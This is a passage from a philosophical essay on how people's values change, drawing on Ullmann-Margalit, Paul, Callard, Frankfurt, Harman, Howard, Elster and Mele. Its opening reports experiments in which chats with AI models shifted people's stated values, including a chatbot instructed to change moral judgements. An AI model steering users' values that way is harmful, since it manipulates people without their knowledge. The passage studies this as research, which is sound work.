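After the conversations, personal focus had risen 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) more than in the group that only read. The effect was similar for all three models and came mostly from higher ratings for success and power, while the uncorrected ratings for concern for others hardly fell. By the end of the third dilemma, the differences from the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The session typically took about half an hour.

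The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time to think may have caused some of the shift. Participants' opinions of the model didn't predict how far their values moved.

In the terms used here, this shift is closest to noise, because people's answers moved while their underlying priorities apparently did not. The conversation probably brought some of their existing values to the front of their minds. The shift wasn't drift, because they were back roughly where they started by the next task. It wasn't value adoption either, since a person who had come to see success as more worth wanting would presumably still have thought so a few minutes later, unless something had changed her mind again. But random noise averages out over a large group, and these answers tended to move in the same direction. A designer who asked people about their values straight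 after such a conversation would therefore get a biased picture, however many people took part.

The effects of other interventions have lasted longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise that still affected people's reported values four weeks later. They also cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Both interventions pushed people in a chosen direction, which may explain why their effects lasted longer. Nobody yet knows whether hundreds of undirected conversations would have a lasting effect.

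### Deeply held values

These experiments support the claim that some preference changes have causes that are not reasons, since meaningless strings of letters are not evidence about holidays and a patch of glue is not an argument for state surveillance. The experiments also show how readily people supply reasons afterwards. Colin can explain fluently why he gave up meat, but the people in the park were fluent too, so his fluency is weak evidence that those reasons changed him. His approval of the change isn't reliable evidence either, since people may approve of a view for reasons they thought of after acquiring it.

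These experiments don't show that the reasons people give are usually made up. The experimenters had to build a special clipboard to get people to defend views they hadn't expressed, and people fooled by such a trick may still be able to recognise their own reasons in ordinary cases. A man who gave up meat because of an argument would give the same explanation as one who invented the argument later, so the explanation alone can't show which of these happened.

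The experiments also provide little evidence about the values people organise their lives around. People mostly rated or priced wines, noises, posters and holidays. In the survey of moral opinions, people were more likely to catch a reversal the more strongly they had agreed or disagreed with the statement, but even when they had chosen 1 or 9, they missed about a third of the reversals. Someone can put a 9 next to a statement about surveillance without ever giving up anything for it, whereas Colin has turned down his mother's roast every Christmas for ten years. He would probably notice if a form said he approved of factory farms. Strandberg and colleagues think that political views can be stable in everyday life and still flexible when people start arguing for them.

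The experiments barely test slower changes. Most of them lasted less than an hour, and apart from the disputed follow-up on holidays, the longest ran for a few weeks. A deep value could survive every one of these manipulations and still weaken over twenty years, through familiarity and small choices that each make the next one easier. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used the word "drifting" for making a large life change by such small steps. To find out how often this happens to deep values, researchers would have to follow people for decades and record what they cared about along the way, because by the end many of them would have a good explanation for their values even if they had drifted into them.

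## How a person comes to hold a new value

Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become boring, as all his friends had when they became parents. Eventually he had a child, became as boring as his friends, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit asks how anyone could judge whether he chose right. He made a mistake according to his earlier preferences, because he became what he had feared, but according to his later ones he had been silly to hesitate.

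Neither set of preferences seems a fair basis for settling the matter. The younger man condemned fatherhood without having experienced it. The father likes his life, but he judges it by preferences that fatherhood gave him, and he might have been just as pleased with himself if he had stayed childless.

The same puzzle can make it look impossible for a person to adopt a new value by her own efforts. If her old values support the new one, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If they don't, she seems to have no reason to acquire it, so it must be something that happened to her, like Joan's distaste for steak. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapted this dilemma from an argument by the philosopher Galen Strawson.

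### Opting, converting and drifting

Ullmann-Margalit's mid-1980s essay *Opting* compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Small decisions, in her sense, are those in which a person has no preference between the options, such as which of several identical sweets to take from a bowl. Big decisions are those that may change the person who makes them.

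Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" to describe knowingly making a big decision. A person who opts believes that they have a real choice, that it will change their core beliefs and desires, and that they can't go back. They also remember the option they rejected and may measure their life against it. Her examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved, and a gifted young person choosing between careers as a concert pianist and a mathematician.

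Someone who is "converting" knows that his life is about to change but feels he has no choice. Afterwards he regards his old life as wrong or wicked. St Paul is the famous case, and Ullmann-Margalit suspected that Tolstoy, who went to live as a peasant, was another. An observer can't tell from a change of religion alone whether someone is converting in this sense, because people also change religion for practical reasons. Gustav Mahler, for example, became a Christian to remove an obstacle to his career.

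Someone who is "drifting" knows that he is making decisions but doesn't realise that any of them is big. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who described people getting locked into a marriage or career without ever definitely choosing it. They also mentioned a study which found that many lawbreakers take up crime this way.

Ullmann-Margalit's "drifting" differs from drift as defined earlier, because it concerns how a person sees his decisions, not whether he sees a reason for what he ends up wanting. A nurse who keeps agreeing to one more shift at a hospice may drift into hospice work in her sense and still learn what is good about caring for the dying. Conversion is also hard to classify, because Ullmann-Margalit thought that it usually results from causes and motives, not reasons, yet converts can give plenty of reasons for their new lives.

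Opting looks like the most rational of the three, but Ullmann-Margalit doubted that decision theory provided a way to do it. According to the theory, a rational choice is the one that best satisfies a person's desires, given his beliefs. Someone who opts may choose carefully by this standard and still end up with different desires and beliefs, and so with a different basis for judging what is rational. Decision theorists can deal with smaller shifts. If a woman learns that it will probably rain, they can calculate how her other beliefs should change, because the connections between her beliefs stay the same. Opting may change those connections too. Ullmann-Margalit compared it to a gestalt switch, as when someone looking at a drawing of a vase suddenly sees two faces. A person who opts knows that a switch is coming but can't tell how things will look afterwards.

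She did suggest one reasonable strategy, breaking the decision into smaller steps. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic with a job offer from abroad can first teach there for a term. But a trial can also begin the change the person wanted to assess. After the term abroad, the academic may have picked up some of the local outlook, and she will use it when she decides whether to stay.

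### What nobody can know beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the puzzle its best-known form in 2014. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she was interested in experiences that teach people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and also change their core preferences and the way they live. Tasting Vegemite for the first time probably only teaches someone what it tastes like. Paul's main example of an experience that does both is becoming a parent.

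To decide whether to have a child the way the woman compared her lottery tickets, a person would need to put a value on each way parenthood might turn out. Paul argued that she can't, because she doesn't know what any of these outcomes would be like for her. Even if she knew, each outcome would have one value by her present preferences and another by the preferences she would have as a mother. She might value a Saturday at the playground far more as a mother than she does now, so the calculation could favour either choice, depending on which preferences she used.

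Many critics have disputed the claim that people can't know what parenthood is like before they have children. Elizabeth Harman argued that people learn something about it by looking after a much younger sibling or watching a close friend become a parent. Nathaniel Sharadin pointed out that would-be parents can expect to be short of money and sleep, and that many of them, such as philosophy graduate students, already know how that feels. Nomy Arpaly attributed the ignorance to poor imagination. People can fail to consider things they could have worked out. For example, most have never considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, it would be cold by the time it reached the stomach.

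Paul replied to Harman that becoming a parent might not be transformative for someone whom similar experiences had already transformed. This reply preserves the definition of a transformative experience but doesn't settle how many experiences meet it. Statistics about other parents don't fully solve the problem either. Sarah Moss considers a case in which half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't say that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is a half.

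Even perfect foresight would solve only part of the problem. The man in Ullmann-Margalit's story correctly predicted how fatherhood would change his personality, but he still needed to know whether to go by his current preferences or his future ones. Pettigrew proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future values together, which leaves open how much weight each should get.

### The music student

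These arguments treat the change as the result of a single decision. Agnes Callard rejected that assumption in her 2018 book *Aspiration*, as The Philosophers' Magazine explains in a review of the same title. Thomason's review, also titled *Aspiration*, describes how people who are thinking of having children imagine and fantasise about it and watch how other people's children behave, often on and off. Deciding to have children is only one part of a longer change.

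Callard defines aspiration as the rational process by which people work to care about something new. Her main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls the student Jane and contrasts her with Brad, who only wants a good grade. Jane wants a good grade too, but unlike Brad, she wouldn't happily take one without learning to appreciate music.

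Jane starts with a dim sense that there is something good in classical music, though she can't say what it is to her own satisfaction. She may have noticed that people she respects love symphonies that don't move her, and suspect that she is missing something.

She therefore considers her own reason for listening incomplete. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic", and in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) she says that a person who acts on one is aware of a defect in her own appreciation. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard says that a proleptic reason has two faces. One appeals to the student as she is now, who would like to get a good grade and seem cultured. The other is the value of music, which only the person she is trying to become will see properly.

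Callard thinks no ordinary reason correctly explains why Jane listens. If Jane said she listened because music is valuable in itself, she would be claiming a love of music she doesn't have yet. If she said she listened for the grade, she would sound like Brad. If she gave both as separate reasons, she would sound like a music lover who had, strangely, signed up for a music appreciation class. Callard adds that an aspirant is embarrassed that grades matter to her, and is trying to become someone who doesn't listen for their sake.

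Jane then has to practise. She makes herself sit through symphonies, promises herself chocolate if she keeps going, and imagines walking into a concert hall as someone who enjoys the music. A person who already loved music wouldn't need to do this. Callard says aspirants repeat things until they get them right, without knowing in advance what "right" is, and sometimes pretend, even to themselves, to be enjoying themselves.

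Since Jane can't yet tell whether she is getting it right, other people have to help her. In a passage of the book quoted in DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self*, Callard says that people who have the expertise and know the student can at some point tell her to try harder or to give up. Jane can also hear her mistakes in the music, without having to take her teacher's word for them. Suppose she writes that a slow movement just repeats the same tune. Her teacher tells her to listen to the cello the second time, and when she replays the recording she hears that the harmony underneath has changed.

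If all goes well, Jane eventually listens to music for its own sake and can say what she used to miss. She also understands what the effort was for, which she couldn't have explained while she was making it. Callard's answer to the dilemma rests on this later understanding. Callard puts the standard of success in the later self, whereas other philosophers had put it in the earlier self, who approves of certain values or sets out to live up to them. Jane's early desires caused her to become a music lover without any influence from the future, but judging whether they were on the right track requires comparing them with what the later Jane appreciates. The new value doesn't follow from her old ones, but she still acquired it through her own work.

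A person can also try to acquire a value and fail. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, recalls that when she began a doctorate in classics, she could have said only that she wanted a fulfilling life. She translated thousands of pages, composed Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She calls her career as a classicist "brief and doomed", but in its better moments she was starting to see the value of it.

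### A standard one can fail to meet

Callard contrasts aspiration with self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve a value they already hold. Her example is almost Colin's story in reverse. She was a vegetarian until she visited relatives in Hungary, decided that refusing their food made her a bad guest, and set out to eat meat and enjoy it. Her appetite for meat was new, but she had always valued hospitality. If Colin had always cared about suffering and had never thought about pigs, he was cultivating himself too, and he was aspiring only if he had to learn to care about animals.

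Learning to care involves more than accepting an argument. Callard follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who held that valuing something includes believing it is good, having feelings about it, tending to see it as a source of reasons, and sensing that these responses are warranted. Callard believes that opera is valuable, for instance, but she wouldn't travel to Germany to hear it. Parfit's former poet similarly still thought poetry was worthwhile after he had stopped wanting to write it. So when Colin closed the book and agreed that animals matter, he may have changed only his opinion about what he ought to value. On Callard's view, he still had to learn to value their welfare.

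Callard says that a person who stops eating meat "from growing distaste", as Joan did, is hard to classify. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, she asks whether the person changed because she saw a reason to be in the new condition. Joan saw no such reason and could only notice that her taste had changed, so by this test the change happened to her. She also had no standard to meet, since there was no wrong way for her to dislike steak. Jane can fail in several ways, for example by confusing looking sophisticated with appreciating the music, or by getting bored and giving up. A person like Jane adopts a value over months or years by doing something she can get wrong, which distinguishes value adoption from drift.

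Katsafanas doubts that any of this requires a special kind of reason. He used to detest running, although he liked being outdoors and clearing his head, and he deliberately kept at it until he loved running for itself. At each stage he had enough ordinary reasons to run, and he gained more as running became easier and he found more to enjoy in it, such as a sense of control over his fatigue. He adds that people often act for reasons without fully understanding their goals. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review, objects that Callard's aspirants have no desire to do what they are doing, only an intellectual respect for it. Most people who take up classical music presumably like some of it already, which makes it less mysterious that they want to like more.

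Katsafanas may well be right about reasons, but Jane would still differ from Joan, and his own example contains the same difference. He got used to running, as Zajonc's participants got used to made-up characters, but he also noticed things about running that he had missed before. If he had only got used to it, his new love of running would have been close to drift, even though he had deliberately set out to acquire it.

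### The recruit

Suppose a lonely nineteen-year-old falls in with a violent gang. He dimly senses that its members have something he lacks, though he can't say what. He runs errands he dislikes, and older members tell him when he gets things wrong. Five years later he says that he finally understands loyalty and that he used to be soft. He has gone through every step that Jane did.

Callard replies that he was never aspiring. She regards aspiration as a way of learning what is valuable, and nobody can learn that something is valuable if it isn't. *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, another chapter of her book, uses becoming a gangster as an example of a pursuit that leads to nothing of value. Someone can pursue it only out of ambition, which for Callard means working towards a large change without learning anything new about why it is worthwhile. She concludes that people are responsible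 for their good values to the extent that they aspired to them, and for their bad ones to the extent that they are to blame for not aspiring to better ones. She blames a person less if he grew up in an abusive environment or one with few chances to learn.

This is consistent, but neither the recruit nor anyone watching him can use it to tell that he isn't learning. They would already have to know that life in the gang is worthless, and he thinks it isn't. Callard accepts that people can regard themselves as aspiring only if they think there is something to aspire to. Her account therefore describes what adopting a value is but provides no independent test for it. The recruit's change is corruption, though to him it may feel just like adopting a value. He may even have learned something real about courage or loyalty and then put it to bad use.

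### Conversion, upbringing and company

Many people acquire values without Jane's long effort. St Paul wasn't trying to become a Christian when he had his vision on the road to Damascus. Callard's account doesn't cover people who acquire a value without trying to. She says that a young adult who goes to Europe to "find herself" isn't aspiring unless she is looking for something more specific. In the interview with Marshall, Callard says she believes nobody acquires values wholly passively, but admits she doesn't yet have an argument for this. She could reply that a vision is quick but learning to live by it takes years, and that some converts give up. Even so, the convert became sure that the new life was worthwhile before he had done any of that work.

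Callard thinks parents and teachers can help people acquire values but typically can't do it for them. She compares two children who learn to appreciate the same piece of music, one with talent, leisure and a musical family, and one who had to struggle without them. The first is probably less responsible for coming to appreciate it. This is plausible for music, but a four-year-old who learns that hitting is wrong isn't searching for anything. At thirty she may have excellent reasons for holding that value, although she never worked towards it. The woman who went to string quartet concerts to keep her husband company is between these cases. She wasn't trying to like the music at first, but if she later began listening for what he heard in it, she became an aspirant then.

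The economist Robin Hanson pressed Callard on the other ways values change. In an earlier episode of their podcast, Minds Almost Meeting, he had said that he mostly heard such change described as "value drift", which people fear in future machines and want to prevent. By the episode *Can We Change Values?*, recorded in 2025, he was arguing that people pick up their values quickly and carelessly and should be open to revising most of them. They could check whether their choices in similar cases are consistent, think harder about what a value leads to, or spend time with people who care about different things. He said that someone who chooses her friends knowing they will influence her is changing her own values, and he saw no reason to favor Callard's method.

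Callard answered that changing one's values differs from causing them to change. Dying would eliminate all of a person's values, but she didn't count it as a way of changing them. Similarly, someone who took a pill that gave her a belief wouldn't be thinking about whether the belief was true. When people doubt a belief, they ask whether it is true, and Callard thought the equivalent for values is trying to appreciate things for the value they really have. She also thought that checking for consistency produces only shallow changes, because people stop when it threatens what they care about most. Hanson said he didn't mind whether a method counted as exercising agency, provided it was effective.

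A pill may be as effective as a year of concerts for someone who only wants different values, but someone who wants better values needs a method that responds to what is good. Some of Hanson's methods do. He told Callard that he had become less libertarian after studying cultural evolution, because the successful cultures he knew of had not been very libertarian. He was responding to evidence, even if he wasn't aspiring to anything. Callard can explain why his change differs from taking a pill, but she has less reason to deny that he changed his own values.

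People can take on the values of those around them with or without a reason. According to Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join. An emigrant might come to care about punctuality without thinking about it, as she might pick up the local accent, or because she notices that people waste less time waiting for each other.

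### Only hindsight?

Once Jane loves music, she can describe her earlier efforts as steps towards it. If she had given up and taken to pottery instead, she might have said she had learned from the concerts that she needed to work with her hands. The conversation with Hanson also shows how flexible these stories are. Hanson said that he used to pursue the usual markers of status and had come to care less about them, partly because he had seen how little successful people got out of them. The events he described also fit Callard's redescription, in which he discovered that what mattered was having insights and then came to care less about the status markers.

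The later Jane's sincerity isn't strong evidence, because the people in the park who defended opinions they had never expressed were sincere too. But aspiration leaves evidence before it succeeds. In her first month, Jane is already embarrassed about caring about the grade, and she would refuse an A if it meant learning nothing. Halfway through the course, her teacher can judge whether she is making progress. A friend could compare her later story with what she said and did at the time. If the woman at the string quartets now claims she always sensed something in the music, but told everyone in the first year that she went for the sandwiches, she probably added the inkling later.

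Such evidence can show that Jane was trying to learn to appreciate something, but not that it was worth appreciating. On Callard's account, the later self sets the standard because she grasps a real value, not merely because she comes later or is happier. The happy father may now understand what his friends saw in the evenings that once looked dull to him. If so, his younger self judged without knowing something important. But if he has only stopped minding being dull, his contentment is no better a guide than his earlier dread to whether he made the right choice.

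## Judging a change by endorsement and by its history

The father who became as boring as his friends is glad that he had a child. Many people would say that a change of preference is acceptable if the person who has changed approves of it on reflection, since nobody is better placed to judge that person's life. Others would first want to know how he came to approve, and would judge the change by the process that led to it, because a woman in a cult may be just as glad that she joined.

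Philosophers developed both tests mainly to answer questions about freedom and about what parents may do to their children, not to distinguish drift from the adoption of a value. People who start with one test usually end up borrowing from the other.

### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Frankfurt called the latter a second-order desire. He used "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts has a second-order desire without a second-order volition if he wants to feel their craving, so that he can understand them better, but doesn't want it ever to make him take the drug.

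Frankfurt imagined three addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. One hates the craving and fights it. Another is delighted with it and would try to revive it if it began to fade. The third, whom Frankfurt called a "wanton", never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. The addict who fights sides with his desire to abstain. Frankfurt thought this made that desire more truly his own, so he could fairly complain that he takes the drug against his will.

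These addicts don't change, but we can apply the same idea to people who do. Joan endorses the loss of her old taste if she is happy to be someone who doesn't want steak, but not if she misses Sunday lunch with her parents and wishes she could enjoy the beef again.

However, we can't tell from this kind of endorsement whether a preference drifted. Joan may be delighted that she lost her taste for steak, because beef is expensive. Her preference still drifted, since the price had nothing to do with why she stopped liking it. People can also adopt a value and wish they hadn't. A man who reads a book about poverty and becomes convinced that he should give away a third of his income may regret reading it.

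Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected more generally to Frankfurt that second-order desires are only more desires. If a man is torn between a craving and a wish to abstain, a wish about those wishes gives him a third desire, and he may not care about that one either. Frankfurt had seen that the series could go on forever, with desires about desires about desires, but he held that a person can end it by committing himself decisively to one of them. Watson found this arbitrary, because refusing to go any further doesn't explain why the desire one stops at has any special authority.

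Watson thought Frankfurt had overlooked the difference between wanting something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in breaking his nose, not even a good that other considerations outweigh. Watson also thought that people deciding what to do usually start by asking which course of action is most worth taking, rather than by inspecting their desires, and that their second-order desires follow from the answer. The woman with the extra ten pounds first judges that she ought to hand it back, and for that reason hopes her honesty will win.

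If Watson is right, Joan endorses her change only if her view of what is worthwhile supports it, so being pleased about it isn't enough. Watson suggested that a person's values are the aims and principles that she would put forward, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as part of a good and defensible life. She has to be cool because a strong desire can make its object seem worthwhile for only as long as the desire lasts. She also has to look past habits that resemble values. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may feel guilty at the thought of leaving her husband, although she can see no justification for staying. Watson denied that she values staying married, even if she still calls divorce "wicked".

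This test is better than Frankfurt's, but Watson's own account shows that it has a limit. He argued that a person can reject some of her values only by relying on others that she keeps. If she stepped back from all of them at once, she would have nothing left to judge with. So when a change affects one or two of her values, she can use the rest to assess it. Colin can ask whether his concern for animals fits with what he thinks about cruelty and fairness. But if a change affects most of what a person cares about, it also changes the standards she uses to judge it.

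### Approval before and after

People can approve of a change before it happens, afterwards, or both, and some of these kinds of approval count for more than others. Jane approved of becoming a music lover before she was one, which is good evidence that she didn't simply drift into it. But we can't require advance approval for every change. The woman at the string quartets hadn't planned to like them. A man brought up to despise foreigners wouldn't have approved in advance of growing fond of the family next door, but that wouldn't have been a reason for him to avoid them.

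Approval afterwards is much easier to get. People even rely on it in advance, when they predict that they will be glad. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. This looks like good reasoning. But a fourteen-year-old girl could reason in the same way that she should have a baby, because if she conceives now, she will love the child and be glad that he exists. Harman takes it as obvious that the girl should wait, and asks what is wrong with her reasoning.

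Predicting that you will be glad you did something is sometimes plainly no reason to do it. A drug might warp someone's view of the world so badly that she enjoyed ruining her life and was glad she had taken it. An explorer might foresee that misleading evidence will convince him that his expedition was a triumph. The girl's case is harder because her later gladness would be reasonable, and she wouldn't be deceived about anything. She might even admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still be unable to wish that her son didn't exist.

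Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Suppose someone reasonably believes that she will later have a reasonable preference for something, and that she will then be no worse than she is now at knowing the facts or judging what is worthwhile. According to the principle, she should already prefer that thing. This applies the reasoning about the junior doctor, who expects to grow wiser, to desires as well as beliefs. That reasoning is plausible for beliefs because beliefs always aim at the truth.

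Harman argues that preferences have no such fixed target. Loving a particular person makes it reasonable to prefer that he exists and is the way he is, even if something else would have been better. Whom we love changes over time, and so does what it is reasonable for us to prefer. The mother's reason at twenty depends on loving her son, so she can't use it at fourteen, before she has him. Nothing she learns in between bears on whether fourteen was a good age to become a mother.

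A simpler diagnosis would be that the girl will be glad whatever she does. If she waits, she will have a different child in her twenties, and will be glad that she waited for him. Harman agrees that an argument that supports both options must be faulty. But a girl who noticed that she would be glad either way might conclude that she can't go wrong, when in fact one of the options is much worse. Nor should people choose whatever would make them gladdest. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can only just afford them. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Mary shouldn't have the fifth child, even though she would be passionately glad of him if she did, and will be only mildly glad that she was sensible if she doesn't.

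Harman accepts some reasoning of this kind. She will be glad that she worked on the paper because working was the better choice, so her gladness is evidence that it was. Her gladness is no longer good evidence if she knows it will come from something else, such as love for someone who wouldn't otherwise have existed, or an inability to identify with the person she would otherwise have become. Harman applies this to someone thinking of joining the army reserves in peacetime. He is lazy and dislikes authority, and he is comfortable with both traits. The army would make him tough and respectful, and would make him admire those qualities. He can safely predict that he will be glad he joined, but he would be wrong to treat that prediction as a reason to join.

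The happy father's approval has both of these weaknesses. He loves his child, and he may no longer be able to imagine himself as the man who stayed out late with interesting people. He is entitled to be glad, but an undecided friend can't learn much from his gladness about whether to have children.

A stricter judge might require approval both before and after the change. This would exclude the army recruit, if he now dislikes the person he would become, and it would include Jane. But it would also exclude Brenda, the atheist who found God in front of the *Pietà*, merely because her conversion took her by surprise. A person can also get around the requirement by changing slowly. An official accepts a calendar from a contractor, then a lunch, and some years later a holiday. He thinks each step is harmless both before and after taking it, so he approves every time, though the man who accepted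 the calendar would have been appalled by the holiday. We could instead ask whether his original self would approve of the final result, but then anyone's younger self could veto anything they later learned gradually.

### The clown's legs

If gladness is weak evidence for someone deciding about her own life, it looks even weaker when she is deciding about someone else's. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, retells a story from the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old clown from the Fratellini family who went on French television to explain why there were so few good young clowns. He said that when he was a child, his father had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. He blessed his father for it and regretted that people now disapproved of such things.

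The father could have correctly predicted that his son would be glad one day. Parents reason like this about piano lessons and unfamiliar food, and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended them. He described overruling a child as a wager that the child will later see the wisdom of it. Howard adds that the child has to endorse the decision itself, not just welcome the outcome. If a father bets his daughter's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, she may be happy to have the money and still think he was wrong to gamble. The old clown, however, endorsed both the decision and the result.

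John Rawls had a more drastic reply to people who appeal to later approval. He imagined a psychiatrist who uses something like shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical belief with a different one. Afterwards the patient sincerely accepts both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought that her acceptance was irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist had been justified. Howard explains that her acceptance seems empty because the justification is circular. The psychiatrist says he may treat her because she will be glad, but he can only explain her being glad by saying that he will have treated her.

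But Howard thinks Rawls dismissed later approval too quickly. Every value has causes, including the values we learned at school. The patient's approval counts for nothing if the treatment merely implants it, but if the treatment starts a longer development, after which she can defend her new outlook on independent grounds, her justification is one the psychiatrist couldn't simply have manufactured.

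Howard proposes comparing the alternatives. Someone may appeal to a child's future attitude if the child will reasonably be glad that the person acted and would reasonably have regretted it if the person hadn't. Harman treats predicted gladness as evidence that holds unless something defeats it, whereas Howard thinks it is never enough by itself, even for small decisions. A woman who spends the evening working on her paper will be glad she did, but she would also be glad if she spent it catching up with an old friend, so her gladness can't show that either was the better choice.

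Comparing alternatives also gives no answer in the case the two philosophers disagree about most. The parents of a deaf baby have to decide whether he should have a cochlear implant, which would give him partial hearing. Harman argues that if he grew up deaf, he would reasonably be glad to be deaf, but that his parents should still choose the implant, because she thinks he would lose more by being deaf than he would gain from belonging to a deaf community. Howard doesn't accept that a deaf person's life is worse. She thinks the child could reasonably be glad of either decision, so his parents have to decide on other grounds.

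The clown's son would probably also be glad whether his father broke his legs or left them alone, so we can't condemn the father by comparing how glad the son would be in each case. Howard condemns the father because a boy with broken legs has few options besides clowning, and his later pride might be no more than a way of coping. Her verdict depends on how the son's approval would come about, so a supporter of the endorsement test can't reach it without also considering the history of the change.

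### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and declares that they are sour. Jon Elster used him in *Sour Grapes* (1983) as the model for a class of preferences that poses a problem for utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. If the fox thinks the grapes are sour, he loses nothing by this measure when somebody keeps them from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he expects not to get them.

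The fox in the fable wrongly believes that the grapes are sour. Another fox might believe nothing false about them and still stop wanting them. Philosophers call his new preference adaptive, meaning that it has adjusted to what is available. By the definitions used here, his preference has drifted, because he sees no reason for the change. The fox in the fable does see a reason, though it is false and suspiciously convenient.

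Elster objected to only some adjustments of desires to circumstances. Stoics and Buddhists recommend wanting less of what one can't have, and a person can follow their advice knowingly. A woman who learns that she will never have children may decide to build a life around her students and nieces, and work at caring about it for its own sake. Elster called this character planning. She knows what she is doing and why, whereas the fox's desire changes through a process he neither chose nor noticed. The two may end up equally contented, and each may approve of the result, in which case only the history of their preferences distinguishes them. The fox's way of adapting probably depends on his not noticing it, since if he realised that he had gone off grapes because they were too high to reach, he would have no reason to think less of them.

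Howard uses Elster's idea to separate the clown from the deaf child. The clown's father has to admit that he is closing off most of his son's possible lives, since that is the purpose of breaking the boy's legs. So he can't tell whether his son's future pride would be genuine or a form of resignation, and he can see this even if he is proud of his own walk. The deaf child's mother can reasonably deny that she is closing off much. Deafness makes some goals harder to reach, but many of the obstacles come from how others treat deaf people, and she can raise her son to pursue as wide a variety of lives as anyone else.

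Howard wanted a test that depends only on how a preference forms, so that nobody would need to decide first which life is better. She probably doesn't have one. People who disagree about whether deafness is worse than hearing will also disagree about whether it narrows a child's options. Counting options won't settle the disagreement, because a girl who practises the violin six hours a day also gives up many other lives, and few people would compare her parents to the clown's father. To explain the difference, we would have to say something about which options matter.

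Elster's test also seems to condemn too much. Suppose a runner ruins her knee, takes up swimming because it is all she can manage, and after a year prefers it to running. She never set out to prefer it. Her taste changed to fit her options, as the fox's did, but it would be odd to tell her that she doesn't really like swimming. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences like hers. He argued that many preferences philosophers had dismissed as sour grapes are rational and worth acting on, and he proposed to distinguish the good ones from the bad by whether the person endorses them on reflection.

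Bruckner acknowledged that it is hard to say how much reflection is enough. Some people might reflect and still endorse something irrational, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. But hardly anyone could meet a standard that required full information about every alternative. His proposal also brings back the test that the fox was supposed to discredit, since the fox endorses his indifference to grapes. The proposal may still be defensible, since the swimmer knows she took up swimming because of her knee and likes it anyway.

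### Finding out how it happened

The philosopher John Christman built a test on this point. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she wouldn't reject the process that produced it after learning about that process and thinking it over. She needn't have chosen or supervised the process. The swimmer passes this test, while the fox presumably fails. Someone whose opinion about surveillance shifted in a choice blindness experiment might say, on learning about the false answers, that he doesn't want an opinion he got in that way, or he might say that he has thought about it since and is glad he was tricked.

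Christman's test is fairer than Elster's to people who were lucky in how they changed. It is also more practical, because we can sometimes carry it out by telling the person what happened and seeing what she says. But the answer depends on the person who gives it, and Rawls's patient would thank her psychiatrist. Christman therefore required that the person's reflection be free from distorting influences. Somebody then has to decide which influences distort reflection and which improve it, without assuming that her new values are wrong.

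Alfred Mele illustrated the difficulty in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with two philosophy professors. Ann works extremely hard because she decided over many years that she cared about philosophy most. Beth is equally talented, but she has other interests and writes less. Their dean, who wants more publications, hires brainwashers to study Ann and secretly give Beth the same values. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy. When she reflects on her devotion, she approves of it as wholeheartedly as Ann approves of hers.

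If we look only at what the two women think now, we have to treat them alike. Frankfurt accepted this, holding that if a person identifies with the desires that move her, it doesn't matter how she came to have them. Mele thought it did matter. Ann formed her values through her own capacity to weigh things up and control what she becomes, while the brainwashers bypassed that capacity in Beth. On Mele's account, it would make no difference if Beth found out what the dean had done and was grateful, as she might well be, given how much she now loves philosophy. His verdict is based on what happened to her, so it doesn't depend on the opinion of a person whom the process has altered.

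Most people will agree with Mele about the first morning. The case is less clear twenty years later. By then Beth will have taught hundreds of students, changed her mind about several problems and perhaps doubted for a time whether philosophy was worth pursuing. If she is still devoted to it after that, she has had many opportunities to reject what the brainwashers gave her. Denying that her love of philosophy is now her own would give one night more weight than the twenty years that followed.

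### Three people who love jazz

Brainwashing and shock therapy are rare, and most of the influences people worry about are milder. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argued that human values are malleable and that only some changes to them are legitimate. She used "legitimate" as political philosophers do when they ask whether a government came to power in the right way, rather than whether it governs well. Judging the process separately let her avoid the puzzle about the happy father, whose old and new standards disagree about the result.

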